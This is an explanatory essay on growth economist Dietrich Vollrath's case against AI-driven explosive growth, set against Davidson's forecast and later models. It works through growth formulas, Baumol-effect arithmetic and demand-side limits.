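# Dietrich Vollrath on why AI would not cause explosive economic growth

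## Vollrath's position and the forecast he rejects

In the debate over AI and the economy, explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP) grows at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Some researchers think AI that can do nearly all human work could cause such growth this century. Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston, thinks it would not, even if such AI arrives. Estimates of AI's effect differ widely. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) relays an illustrative calculation in which replacing all cognitive labour produces a one-time 19% rise in total GDP, spread over a few decades. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes Silicon Valley claims that growth will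 reach 20 to 30% or more every year.

Vollrath received his doctorate from Brown University in 2005, according to his entry in RePEc, an online index of economics research. He wrote *Fully Grown*, a book on slowing economic growth. His Growth Economics Blog was new when a University of Bristol page recommended it in 2014. In June 2023 he moved it to Substack as the Economic Growth Blog.

### Output and productivity

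Much of the dispute turns on a distinction that economists write as a formula:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output, which for the whole world is GWP. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and other durable things used in production, and L is labour. F is a rule that combines these inputs into a single total. A is productivity, the output from each unit of combined input. If A doubles while K and L stay the same, output doubles. Economists commonly assume that F has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour also doubles output, on the reasoning that one could build and staff a copy of every factory.

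At 30% annual growth, output doubles in 2.6 years (ln 2 divided by ln 1.3), compared with 23 years at 3%, roughly the recent pace. A decade of 30% growth would increase world output almost fourteenfold, while a decade at 3% would increase it by about a third.

### Davidson's forecast

Vollrath answered the version of the forecast set out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined such AI as AI that causes growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year, and had put the chance of it by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson asked whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing estimates like hers.

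Davidson starts from two historical records that support different forecasts. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over ten thousand years, though, the growth rate of world output has risen. It first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold rises took some 6,400 years and the next about 500, so extending the series gives 30% within decades. Because the ancient figures are highly uncertain and he wants a mechanism, Davidson does not base his case on this extrapolation.

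Davidson proposes a feedback loop between people, ideas and output. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor society more output feeds more people. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, but only one can use a particular machine. Doubling people and machines doubles output, and doubling the stock of technology as well more than doubles it, so growth accelerates as the loop repeats. The loop broke around 1880 because families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output no longer meant extra people, and growth settled at a roughly steady rate. Davidson argues that AI could close the loop again. If firms can build systems that do the work of employees and researchers, they can use output to get more labour directly, and that labour produces more ideas.

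The historical evidence for this loop is suggestive but rather thin. Davidson cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance would produce that match once in 120 tries, but other explanations are possible. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants to domesticate than Australia. Davidson also reports that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Another jump would be consistent with that history but can't be predicted from it.

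Davidson's argument about capital does not depend on ancient history. A society can accumulate capital by reinvesting output, but at present this runs into diminishing returns. If it keeps adding laptops, for example, it eventually runs out of people to use them. AI that could also do the laptop user's job would remove this limit, and capital could then produce the output needed to buy more capital. In many standard growth models, the threshold for this is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. The elasticity measures how readily one input replaces the other when their relative prices change, and above one, enough capital can stand in for any worker. He thinks AI could cause explosive growth only if it sped up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in research and in putting new technology to use as well as in production.

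Another argument, from ignorance, is that growth has risen by large multiples before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. An economist in 1600 is unlikely to have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. This is a reason to put some probability on explosive growth, but it is little help in deciding how much.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He puts the probability above 10% in the main text and at about 30% in an appendix, where he adds that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%. He also gives a probability of about 40% to stagnation, with growth per person staying near or below the bottom of its recent range.

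Vollrath's scepticism is closer to the professional norm. Davidson reports a 2018 survey in which experts forecast the average growth of world output per person out to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1% a year, and none put the 90th percentile above 6%. But the survey had no question about explosive growth, and an average over many decades can hide a short period of it. Seventy years at 2% followed by ten years at 30% would average only 5.1%.

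### Vollrath's answer

Vollrath was an optimist about robots before he argued against Davidson. Climateer Investing's *Beating a Dead (robotic) Horse* (2015) reprints the opening of a blog post in which he calls robots and AI a recurring theme of his and says he has generally argued for optimism about them. He thought optimists and pessimists differed mainly over whether society still had time to prepare, as optimists believed, or machines were already displacing human labour, as pessimists did. The post also addresses the worry that machines will replace workers as they replaced horses. DeLong (2016), in *Must-read*, quotes Vollrath's reply that people are apes, and apes are social, so "we have a built-in demand for being around other people" and will go on paying for it. This reply rests on what people want, as does his later argument against Davidson.

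Vollrath's review of Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, consists of answers to a questionnaire, followed by an email exchange in which the two debate the points. The document identifies him only as the reviewer, but Appendix H in an archived copy of the report lists him among those who reviewed the final version and links to the document.

In the questionnaire, Vollrath estimated how likely explosive growth would be if AI systems could replace humans in all tasks. He put the probability at about 0% for GWP and about 20% for productivity, with a question mark after the second figure.

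Vollrath later gave the same verdict in "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?", a post published on his *Economic Growth Blog* on 11 July 2023. In the subtitle, he tells readers that they need not read the post, since the answer is no. The post is still the newest on a copy of the blog's front page that has a 2025 copyright notice. He gives his detailed reasons in the earlier review.

Both of Vollrath's probabilities assume the AI exists, so they aren't comparable to Davidson's overall 30%, which includes the chance that the AI never gets built. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth at about 60% in a world with AI robots that can each replace a human worker at lower cost. He multiplies 80%, his confidence that the robots would tend to drive explosive growth, by 75%, the chance that no unanticipated bottleneck prevents it. The two men therefore differ by some 60 percentage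 points on nearly the same assumption, and a better forecast of when the AI will arrive would not narrow that gap.

Most of Vollrath's criticism concerns the bottleneck figure, which Davidson says he did very little research on. In effect, Vollrath identifies human preferences as a bottleneck and thinks they will almost certainly limit growth.

A literal 0% is hard to defend for an event this uncertain, and Vollrath's figure is better read as a firm no than as the result of a calculation. His wording was offhand, and he conceded in the emails that much of the world is still poor enough that his objections would take a long time to apply, perhaps a century.

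The gap between his two numbers follows from the formula. A 30% rise in A produces a 30% rise in Y only if the combined inputs, F(K, L), hold steady. People choose how much to work and invest, and they choose differently when they are richer. Suppose they let combined inputs shrink by 10% in the year that productivity jumps by 30%. Output then rises by only 17%, since 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, so productivity growth is explosive but output growth falls well short of explosive. Output can also grow quickly while A stands still, if machines can do the work of labour and capital accumulates. Vollrath objects that Davidson's question concerns Y, while much of the case for answering yes comes from models of research, which explain A. Inferring growth in Y from growth in A requires an assumption about how people will behave.

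Vollrath had separated GDP from technical progress before. In a passage quoted by Planet3.0 (2014), he imagines that once Diet Coke had been invented, Coca-Cola could produce copies for free. GDP would fall, he wrote, because the company's revenue would drop to almost nothing. This is right for GDP in current prices, but the effect on inflation-adjusted GDP depends on whether statisticians value the free cans at the old price or the new one. Philip Trammell, an economist who also reviewed Davidson's report, has since argued more generally that, given self-replicating, general-purpose robots, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse could happen. The Diet Coke example is about what GDP measures, but in his review Vollrath makes a claim about behaviour. He argues that people may choose to supply less work and capital, in which case even a perfect statistic would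 show less output.

He also objected to where the report seemed to place the burden of proof. He agreed with Davidson that nobody can dismiss explosive growth merely because it has not happened yet, since someone in 1750 would have forecast no growth from the evidence then available. But he did not count this as an argument for explosive growth. He thought the natural starting point was the 1 to 4% annual growth the world has seen since about 1850, and that anyone who expects 30% should have to show how it could happen. He gave the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds by 18, but she weighed a little over 100. He said that a theory of how bodies develop predicts weight far better than extrapolation does.

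Davidson replied that he had meant to compare two possible defaults, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the rising growth of the past 10,000, and he edited the report's abstract to make this clearer. The daughter example is a good objection to simply extending the long-run curve. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's main argument, which includes a mechanism for faster growth and a reason why that mechanism stopped working around 1880. Biologists also know far more about why children stop growing than economists know about why growth has held near 2%.

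Vollrath wanted a report on the conditions under which explosive growth could occur. The condition he took most seriously was AI doing the research.

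## How AI could speed up growth, and how much of this he accepts

Vollrath called the use of AI in research the single best argument for explosive growth that Davidson had. He was thinking of the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones set out in 1995 and which many economists now use to explain productivity. In this model researchers produce ideas, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in September 2025, use a version that amounts to this:

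g = c · R^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of productivity, A is its level, R is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly growth responds to research effort, and is below one if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

If R stays fixed, A keeps rising and g shrinks towards zero. Growth holds steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, and that gives a simple rule for the long run:

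g = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

As long as people do the research, R cannot grow faster than the population forever, so population growth limits productivity growth. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third. At that value, if the research workforce grows at 2% a year, productivity grows at about 0.67% a year.

In Vollrath's example, AI replaces human researchers. If the stock of AI grows by 20% a year where the stock of researchers could grow by only 2%, he wrote, productivity growth should rise by a factor of about ten. The rule gives 6.7% a year instead of 0.67%. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate as before, but this lowers both figures in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays at ten.

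A tenfold increase from that base, to 6.7% a year, is still far from explosive. If λ/β is one third, productivity rises in the long run with the cube root of research effort, so research effort would have to multiply by about 2.2 (1.3 cubed) every year for productivity to grow by 30% a year. Even with λ equal to one, productivity growth in Vollrath's example would also take about 12 years to get halfway from 0.67% to 6.7%.

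Computing power has been growing about that fast. Trammell and Korinek report that the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. They calculate that the chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software used computation as efficiently as the brain does. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so its share has room to grow, but by no more than about fiftyfold.

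### Whether research can pay for itself

Vollrath assumed that the stock of AI would grow at 20%. Trammell and Korinek ask what would keep it growing if AI did the research but people still had to do the other work. The chips have to be made from ordinary output, so a 1% rise in productivity provides about 1% more research capital. That extra capital raises the flow of ideas by λ%, but the higher productivity makes ideas β% harder to find. If λ is smaller than β, each round of productivity gains is smaller than the last. With λ/β at one third, fully automating research raises long-run productivity growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Productivity could grow rapidly at first, while capital moved into research, but Vollrath's tenfold increase would last only as long as something else kept the stock of AI growing.

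The result depends heavily on λ/β, and estimates of this ratio vary widely. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that researchers' average ability fell as more people went into research. Without that decline, they estimate the ratio at about 0.6. AI would avoid the decline because a laboratory could run many copies of its best system. Trammell and Korinek infer a ratio above one for software and about five for semiconductors, if the semiconductor industry gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere. When the ratio is above one, the loop gets stronger with each cycle and growth accelerates, even if production always needs people.

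A ratio below one could be enough if higher output also led to more investment in ordinary machinery. When capital has a one-third weight in production, the condition in Trammell and Korinek's review is a ratio above two thirds. Bloom's estimate is well below that, and Ekerdt and Wu's is slightly below it. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, which Korinek wrote with Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, develops a more general version. Trammell and Korinek describe it as a model in which better hardware and better software both add to the number of virtual researchers. This matters because the high estimates come from those two industries, but it would be a mistake to apply a ratio measured in chips or software to farming and medicine as well.

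In some theories, research has a limit that adding more AI researchers could not remove. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, productivity growth has a maximum speed. Firms might also stop investing in new products if rivals overtook them too quickly for them to earn a profit. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that research may need information that only real economic activity can supply, such as how a new machine performs in use, in which case even millions of virtual researchers would soon be waiting for data.

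### AI in research so far

Vollrath said only that AI could "conceptually" grow much faster than the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek collect some later evidence in their 2025 revision. One study they cite compared 11 groups of occupations and found that language models could affect the work of scientists and researchers most. Another found that AI contributes to firms' growth mainly by speeding up product innovation.

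The same review also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of task AI systems can handle was doubling about every seven months. This does not give a growth rate for R, because doubling the length of task a model can handle is not the same as doubling the number of researchers.

Economic growth was not rising by the time of that revision, and a study of language models found that they had improved productivity only modestly. Trammell and Korinek warn against reading much into this, because if AI automates research first, economic data would show little sign of a jump in growth before it happened.

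Vollrath had a different doubt, about how many products all this research could improve, which is part of why he gave explosive productivity growth only about a 20% chance. He wrote that AI might invent a lighter material that makes aeroplanes cheaper, but he questioned how it would innovate on a massage parlour, a restaurant meal or an exercise class. He added that people would not always want an innovation. For example, he did not want a meal at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient.

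This is more convincing as a point about taste than about technology. The question he was answering assumed AI that could replace humans in all tasks, which would include giving a massage. A restaurant's ingredients, energy and bookkeeping could also get cheaper without anyone hurrying the diners. His examples work best where the customer is paying for a person's time and attention, which no amount of research would change.

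### AI in production

AI could also raise output without any new ideas, by doing the work itself. Vollrath suggested that Davidson look at older work by Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They showed that if capital can replace labour easily enough, output per person can keep growing merely because people accumulate more capital. Vollrath thought AI, perhaps in the form of a robot, might raise the elasticity to that point. He noted that this might have the same result as productivity growth, though it would not be productivity growth.

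The capital stock grows by whatever people invest, less whatever wears out:

growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − d

The saving rate s is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is output per unit of capital, and d is the rate of depreciation. Suppose people invest 25% of output, the capital stock is worth three years of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. With a fixed workforce and no new technology, diminishing returns lower Y/K as capital grows, and when Y/K reaches 0.2, all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital.

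In the AK model, output is proportional to capital alone:

Y = A · K

Output per unit of capital is now A, however much capital there is, and output grows at sA − d for as long as people keep investing. For output to grow at 30% a year with the same saving and depreciation rates, A has to be 1.4, because 0.25 × 1.4 − 0.05 = 0.30. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the machines wore out at 20% a year, as computers might, A would have to be 2.

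To drive rapid growth, machines therefore have to be cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to replace people. If capital earns about a third of output and is worth three years of output, an extra unit of capital today yields about 11% of its cost per year. Suppose that yield stayed at 11% however much capital people accumulated. At a 25% saving rate, new investment would add less than 3% a year to the capital stock while 5% wore out, so accumulation alone could not sustain growth. For 30% annual growth, AI would have to raise the yield more than twelvefold.

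Some researchers think growth that fast is quite possible. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three reasons growth could speed up about tenfold. Investment can enlarge an AI workforce, which would restore the increasing returns of Davidson's feedback loop. That workforce could also grow very quickly, and rapid automation could raise output a lot in a short time. They also consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. Pethokoukis (2023), in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, reports their estimate that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not".

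Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is the more dependable of the two routes. Across a wide range of models, machines that can replace labour and build more machines raise growth dramatically, even if people still do all the research. A fixed supply of land and other natural resources makes less difference than one might expect, because payments for natural resources are below 5% of output. In a model with a 5% resource share and a constant population, productivity growth of 1.5% a year produces output growth of 30% once machines can do all the work. With a capital share of one third, as now, the same productivity growth produces output growth of only about 2.2%. Trammell and Korinek allow that resources could slow growth more later on.

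They also argue that full automation would probably come even if robots stopped improving. Wages rise as the economy grows, while the cost of a robot, measured in output, stays the same. Once wages are high enough, the robot is cheaper than the worker, provided someone knows how to build one that can do the job.

Vollrath accepted a good deal of this. When Davidson suggested in their emails that AI-controlled robots could replace workers until Y = AK, Vollrath replied that this was "probably eventually right", but added that people might then choose to hold less capital. So they agreed on what technology could make capital sufficient for growth, and on roughly what the economy would look like with it.

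The word "eventually" covers a long period in which machines do most but not all tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that within individual tasks in the US economy, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They argue that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. But they also argue that weak links, the tasks machines do not yet do well, would restrain an explosion. A model in Trammell and Korinek's review illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose people do every task at first, the tasks are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, and machines then take over half of them. Even with unlimited machines, output can rise at most fourfold. If machines take over 90%, the limit is a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise would allow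 decades of very fast growth, but growth from adding machines would still stop until someone automated the remaining tasks.

### The burden of proof

Vollrath wanted Davidson to start from growth of 1 to 4% a year because he trusted the theory behind it more than a curve. He wrote that the standard models have plausible mechanisms and that it is very hard to make them produce explosive growth. Davidson argued that most of these models produce steady exponential growth only under knife-edge conditions, meaning that some quantity must have exactly the right value. He took this as a reason to doubt that growth would stay steady for the rest of the century.

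The AK model is the clearest example of a knife-edge, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains. If the exponent on capital is slightly below one, growth fades, and if it is slightly above one, growth accelerates without limit. In practice, small deviations from one may change growth only gradually. With an exponent of 0.95 and initial growth of 30%, capital could increase a thousandfold before its growth rate fell to about 20%.

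Vollrath agreed that AK and other early models had needed very particular assumptions, and he doubted that economists still relied on them. He did not think this criticism applied to semi-endogenous models, which connect productivity growth to the number of people doing research, whether or not that number grows exponentially. If population growth slows, productivity growth should slow too, and he thought the evidence so far was consistent with that. He also pointed out that he trusted the biology behind his daughter's growth even though it depended on many precise conditions, such as having the right hormone levels.

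This is a fair defence of the models, but it weakens his own starting point. If population growth falls towards zero and people still do the research, the semi-endogenous model implies that productivity growth will also fall towards zero, so it gives no reason to expect growth of 1 to 4% for another century. His remark that the models rarely produce explosive growth is also true only while production depends on human labour. Trammell and Korinek get very fast growth from standard assumptions once machines can replace that labour. Vollrath had asked for a mechanism, and he accepted most of this one.

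Vollrath and Davidson largely agreed on how to frame the question. After Davidson explained what he had meant, Vollrath said the framing was "not over the top" and suggested a new opening for the report. Davidson could start with the 2% annual growth per person that rich countries have averaged for over a century, then ask whether AI might remove the limits that the usual models assume. Vollrath called the 2% norm "more of a straw man", something for Davidson to set up and then question. His own forecast of almost no chance of explosive output growth depended much more on what people would want to buy.

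## How demand would slow the growth

Vollrath thinks explosive growth could "eat itself". AI would improve some products faster than others, and the fastest-improving ones would become so cheap that people would spend a shrinking share of their money on them. Overall growth would then depend mostly on the products that improved slowly. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

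### The arithmetic

In Vollrath's example, productivity grows by 50% a year for product A and 10% a year for product B. After one year, A's price has fallen by about 27% relative to B's. People buy more of A, but how much more depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two products. Vollrath thinks different kinds of shoes are close substitutes, while shoes and live concerts are complements, because people want some of both. If A and B are complements, the elasticity is below one, so the extra purchases of A don't make up for its lower price, and A's share of spending falls.

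Productivity growth in the whole economy is an average across all products, weighted by their expenditure shares:

g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here sᵢ is product i's share of total spending (not the saving rate, as before), and gᵢ is the growth rate of productivity in making it. If people go on supplying the same labour and capital, output also grows at g. The shares follow relative prices:

s_A / s_B is proportional to (p_A / p_B)^(1 − ε)

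The p's are prices and ε is the elasticity. Vollrath did not specify ε or the starting shares. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B each start with half of spending and that ε is 0.5.

| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of spending | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Overall growth per year | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| Output (start = 1) | 1 | 7 | 25 |

Growth falls towards B's rate of 10%, as Vollrath said it would, and almost immediately stops being explosive. But output is 25 times higher after 20 years, and 10% is still about three times the recent growth rate.

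Output has a ceiling only if B never improves at all. The most it can multiply is then

s_B^(−1/(1 − ε))

where s_B is B's starting share. With ε at 0.5, this gives the same limits as Trammell and Korinek's model of partial automation: fourfold if B starts with half of spending and a hundredfold if it starts with a tenth. In the second case, moving all labour and capital into B raises the output of B tenfold, and unlimited A accounts for the other factor of ten. Vollrath also gave a harsher example, with productivity growing by 100% a year in A and not at all in B. From equal shares, growth would drop from 50% to about 3% within ten years, and output would be nearly four times higher, close to its limit.

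The strength of Vollrath's argument depends on how much people spend on things AI cannot improve, and on how readily they would accept substitutes for them. He doesn't estimate either in his review of Davidson's report.

### The shift into services

Vollrath's evidence is that manufacturing has become a smaller part of the economy even though its productivity has grown much faster than that of services. When refrigerators became cheaper, people spent the savings on holidays, surgery or classes instead of buying ten or twelve refrigerators.

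Vollrath had set out the history in *Baumol's Cost Disease*, a chapter of *Fully Grown* (2020). Baumol argued that labour is incidental to a good such as an air conditioner, but is often what the customer buys in a service. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences don't want to hear it in twelve minutes. Between 1980 and 2016, US prices rose almost twelvefold for higher education and almost fivefold for health care, while prices for clothing and household durables stayed roughly flat. Services rose from about 40% of consumer spending in 1950 to about 70% in 2017.

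Vollrath illustrates the shift with people who want exactly one hour of yoga for every head of lettuce. They have 20 hours of labour, and each product takes an hour to make, so they produce ten of each. If growing a lettuce then takes only half an hour, they move some labour from lettuce to yoga and end up with 13.3 of each. They are better off, but more of their labour now goes to yoga, where productivity has not improved.

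The shift into services has had a small measured effect on growth. US growth in GDP per person fell from 2.25% a year in 1950–2000 to 1.00% in 2000–2016. In slides for a 2021 talk on his book *Fully Grown*, Vollrath (2021) attributed 0.20 of the lost 1.25 percentage points, about a sixth, to the shift into services. He attributed 0.80 to smaller families and ageing, 0.15 to less movement of workers and activity between firms, and 0.10 to less geographic mobility.

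The drag on growth gets larger as the gap between fast and slow products widens. A drag of 0.2 points would hardly matter to an economy growing at 30%, but in the 50% and 10% example the drag reaches 13 points within a decade. The American record supports Vollrath's claim that demand slows growth, but it can't show by how much it would do so with AI.

The record also doesn't clearly show that products are complements. In the book, Vollrath followed Baumol in attributing much of the shift toward services to rising incomes. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on services even if relative prices stay the same, so manufacturing could lose share for that reason alone. Models fitted to the postwar US economy also imply that broad categories of services are substitutes for one another. If so, the slowest-improving services need not come to dominate the economy.

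Computers' share of income is better evidence of complementarity. Jones and Tonetti report that this share fell from about 4.3% of US business income around 2000 to about 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as Vollrath's argument implies for product A.

Baumol's own example, live music, shows that the pattern does not always hold. Coey (2025) points out that recordings have become a good substitute for it, and that Baumol acknowledged this in 1967. When one sector becomes far more productive than another, firms have a strong incentive to find a way to replace the expensive product with something made by the cheap method. The elasticity of substitution depends partly on technology, so past estimates of it may not hold once AI can teach or diagnose illness.

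### Exceptions

Vollrath said his argument would fail if AI brought fast progress in every product. If even the slowest improved by 20% a year, he wrote, the economy would tend towards 20% growth. He thought such wide progress unlikely, but he was answering a question about AI that could replace humans in all tasks. With such AI, the slow products would mainly be those whose buyers insist on a human or those that depend on something scarce, such as a beach. Growth of 20% would still transform the world economy, though it would fall short of the definition of explosive.

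He also accepted that substitutes would reverse the result. If people spend a larger share of their money on whatever gets cheaper, the fastest-improving product makes up more and more of the economy, and overall growth approaches that product's rate. Davidson suggested military power as an example, and Vollrath agreed. Countries that compete for influence might respond to cheaper weapons by spending more on them, because each wants more than its rivals have.

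Davidson also replied that AI could let poor countries catch up with rich ones. Average world income is about a sixth of average US income, so if everyone caught up with the US, GWP would rise about sixfold, which would take seven years at 30% a year. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument, because billions of people still lack the durable goods that people in rich countries take for granted. He added that if GWP grew at 30%, everyone would soon be rich enough for the demand effects to appear. This is true, but by then the world would already have had several years of explosive growth.

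Vollrath's most far-reaching concession was about health. Davidson imagined robots that could mine materials and build more robots without human help. People might soon have all the robot butlers they wanted, he said, but keep building robots to do medical research. Vollrath agreed, writing, "I always want more health, but I won't always want more butlers." He thought demand for health might even grow faster as life became more comfortable.

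Unlimited demand for health would not by itself produce fast growth, because health care has been one of the slow products, and g falls as the share of spending on a slow product rises. But the robots and laboratories would count as investment, which is part of GWP, so output could grow very fast for as long as people kept building them, even if cures came slowly.

### How high the ceiling might be

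Late in the exchange, Vollrath wrote that higher productivity would slow further productivity growth, and that the open question was by how much. He was sure that productivity would reach a maximum, but he was open to it being 100 or 1,000 times today's level and taking "decades or centuries" to reach.

This is hard to reconcile with a probability of about 0%. At 30% a year, output takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold and about 26 to rise a thousandfold. Centuries would be the right timescale if growth stayed near its present rate, since a hundredfold rise at 3% a year takes about 156 years.

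Growth would slow well before output reached the ceiling. Suppose that products that account for nine tenths of spending improve by 50% a year, the rest never improve, and the elasticity is again 0.5. The ceiling is then 100 times initial output. Growth starts above 40% and stays above 30% for seven or eight years, by which time output has risen more than tenfold. A smaller improvable share or a lower elasticity would shorten that period or eliminate it. Demand could therefore keep explosive growth brief, but a ceiling as high as the one Vollrath allowed would not rule it out. His 0% must therefore depend partly on his other argument, that people would supply less labour and capital.

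### Weak links in production

The same arithmetic applies to the tasks that go into making a product. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, so plentiful output of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They calculate that unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only about 18%. But their formula holds the output of every other task fixed. If the people and capital released from cognitive work could all move into the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, the gain would be nearly 80%.

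Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they found that this would make output 4% higher by 2040 than under constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. The March version lowered the 2060 figure to 13%, assuming AI continues the historical pattern of automation. It also considers a case where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% by 2040. Jones (2026) raised that growth rate to 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May.

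These results support Vollrath's view that slow parts of an economy can hold back the rest for a long time, but not his answer to Davidson's question, which was about AI that can do everything. In the March simulations, growth explodes once machines do all tasks. In the computer-industry case, income becomes infinite around 2060, which can't happen but indicates how strong the feedback is. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which human workers improve.

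The slow start depends on some weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly industries had automated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each period. For US business as a whole, they estimated that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved the automation rates, that minimum fell to 0.1. They say the numbers may change.

Others object to the structure of the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand, and AI can improve itself only through the general growth of ideas. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30%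 by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

A simulation by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, also includes bottlenecks between tasks but produces much faster growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI has automated about 50 to 70%. They then added obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors unsure how far automation will go, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

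Epoch's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because of the elasticity, which is about 0.6 in Epoch's default settings. If half of the economy became unlimited and all the resources released from it could move to the other half, output could rise 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and 5.8-fold with 0.6. The simulation also puts the best amount of AI investment for 2025 alone at $25 trillion, when total pay worldwide was about $50 trillion. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The simulation is better evidence that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth than of when such growth would begin.

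### Human-made goods and new goods

If AI can do every task, production of a good is most certain to stay slow when people want a human to make it. Vollrath predicted, in what he called pure speculation, that people would deliberately move into making things by hand and selling them "on the basis of their inefficiency". Erdil and Besiroglu, who consider a preference for human-made goods as one objection to explosive growth, suggest that people who raise it may not be taking seriously enough the idea of AI that can flexibly replace human labour.

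This reply works where customers care only about the result, as a patient might with a scan, but it is weak where they are paying for the human, as with a priest or a favourite singer. Coey notes that technology cannot, by definition, perfectly replace authenticity that only humans can provide. The size of the effect depends on what share of their spending people would reserve for such things. If the share is a tenth and the elasticity is 0.5, the hundredfold rise worked out above would be possible.

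Vollrath's last exception was new products. If AI invented a product C, people would shift spending to it, and he thought this could keep output growth high at least for a while. But by the share formula, C raises growth only if its own output grows faster than the average. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that new goods can also lower growth. In his example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances eventually grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people value an extra unit of it less, and spending shifts to music. GDP growth falls towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well.

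AI could repeat this on a large scale by inventing new things faster than it made each of them plentiful. Trammell compares the process to publishing. Anyone can now have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for nothing, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In one version of his model, every product in turn becomes free and unlimited, yet GDP growth never rises, because spending has by then moved to newer products.

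This gives Vollrath a stronger case about measured GWP than the one he made, though the future it describes would still not be ordinary. Coey similarly argues that growth can fall to zero in an enormously rich society, because the goods that made it rich have become too cheap to carry much weight in the average.

Trammell still does not think explosive growth is close to impossible. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. He also allows for the chance that growth would stay below that level even if everything were automated. Combining the two, he puts even odds on growth peaking at no more than ten times its current rate, which is roughly where explosive growth begins.

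## Why higher productivity might not mean more output

Vollrath's other objection is that people might not use higher productivity to produce more. He borrowed a line from the economist Alex Tabarrok: "The growth rate in heaven is zero." People could instead produce the same amount with less labour and capital, and Vollrath thinks that those who were getting rich very quickly would often cut back on both.

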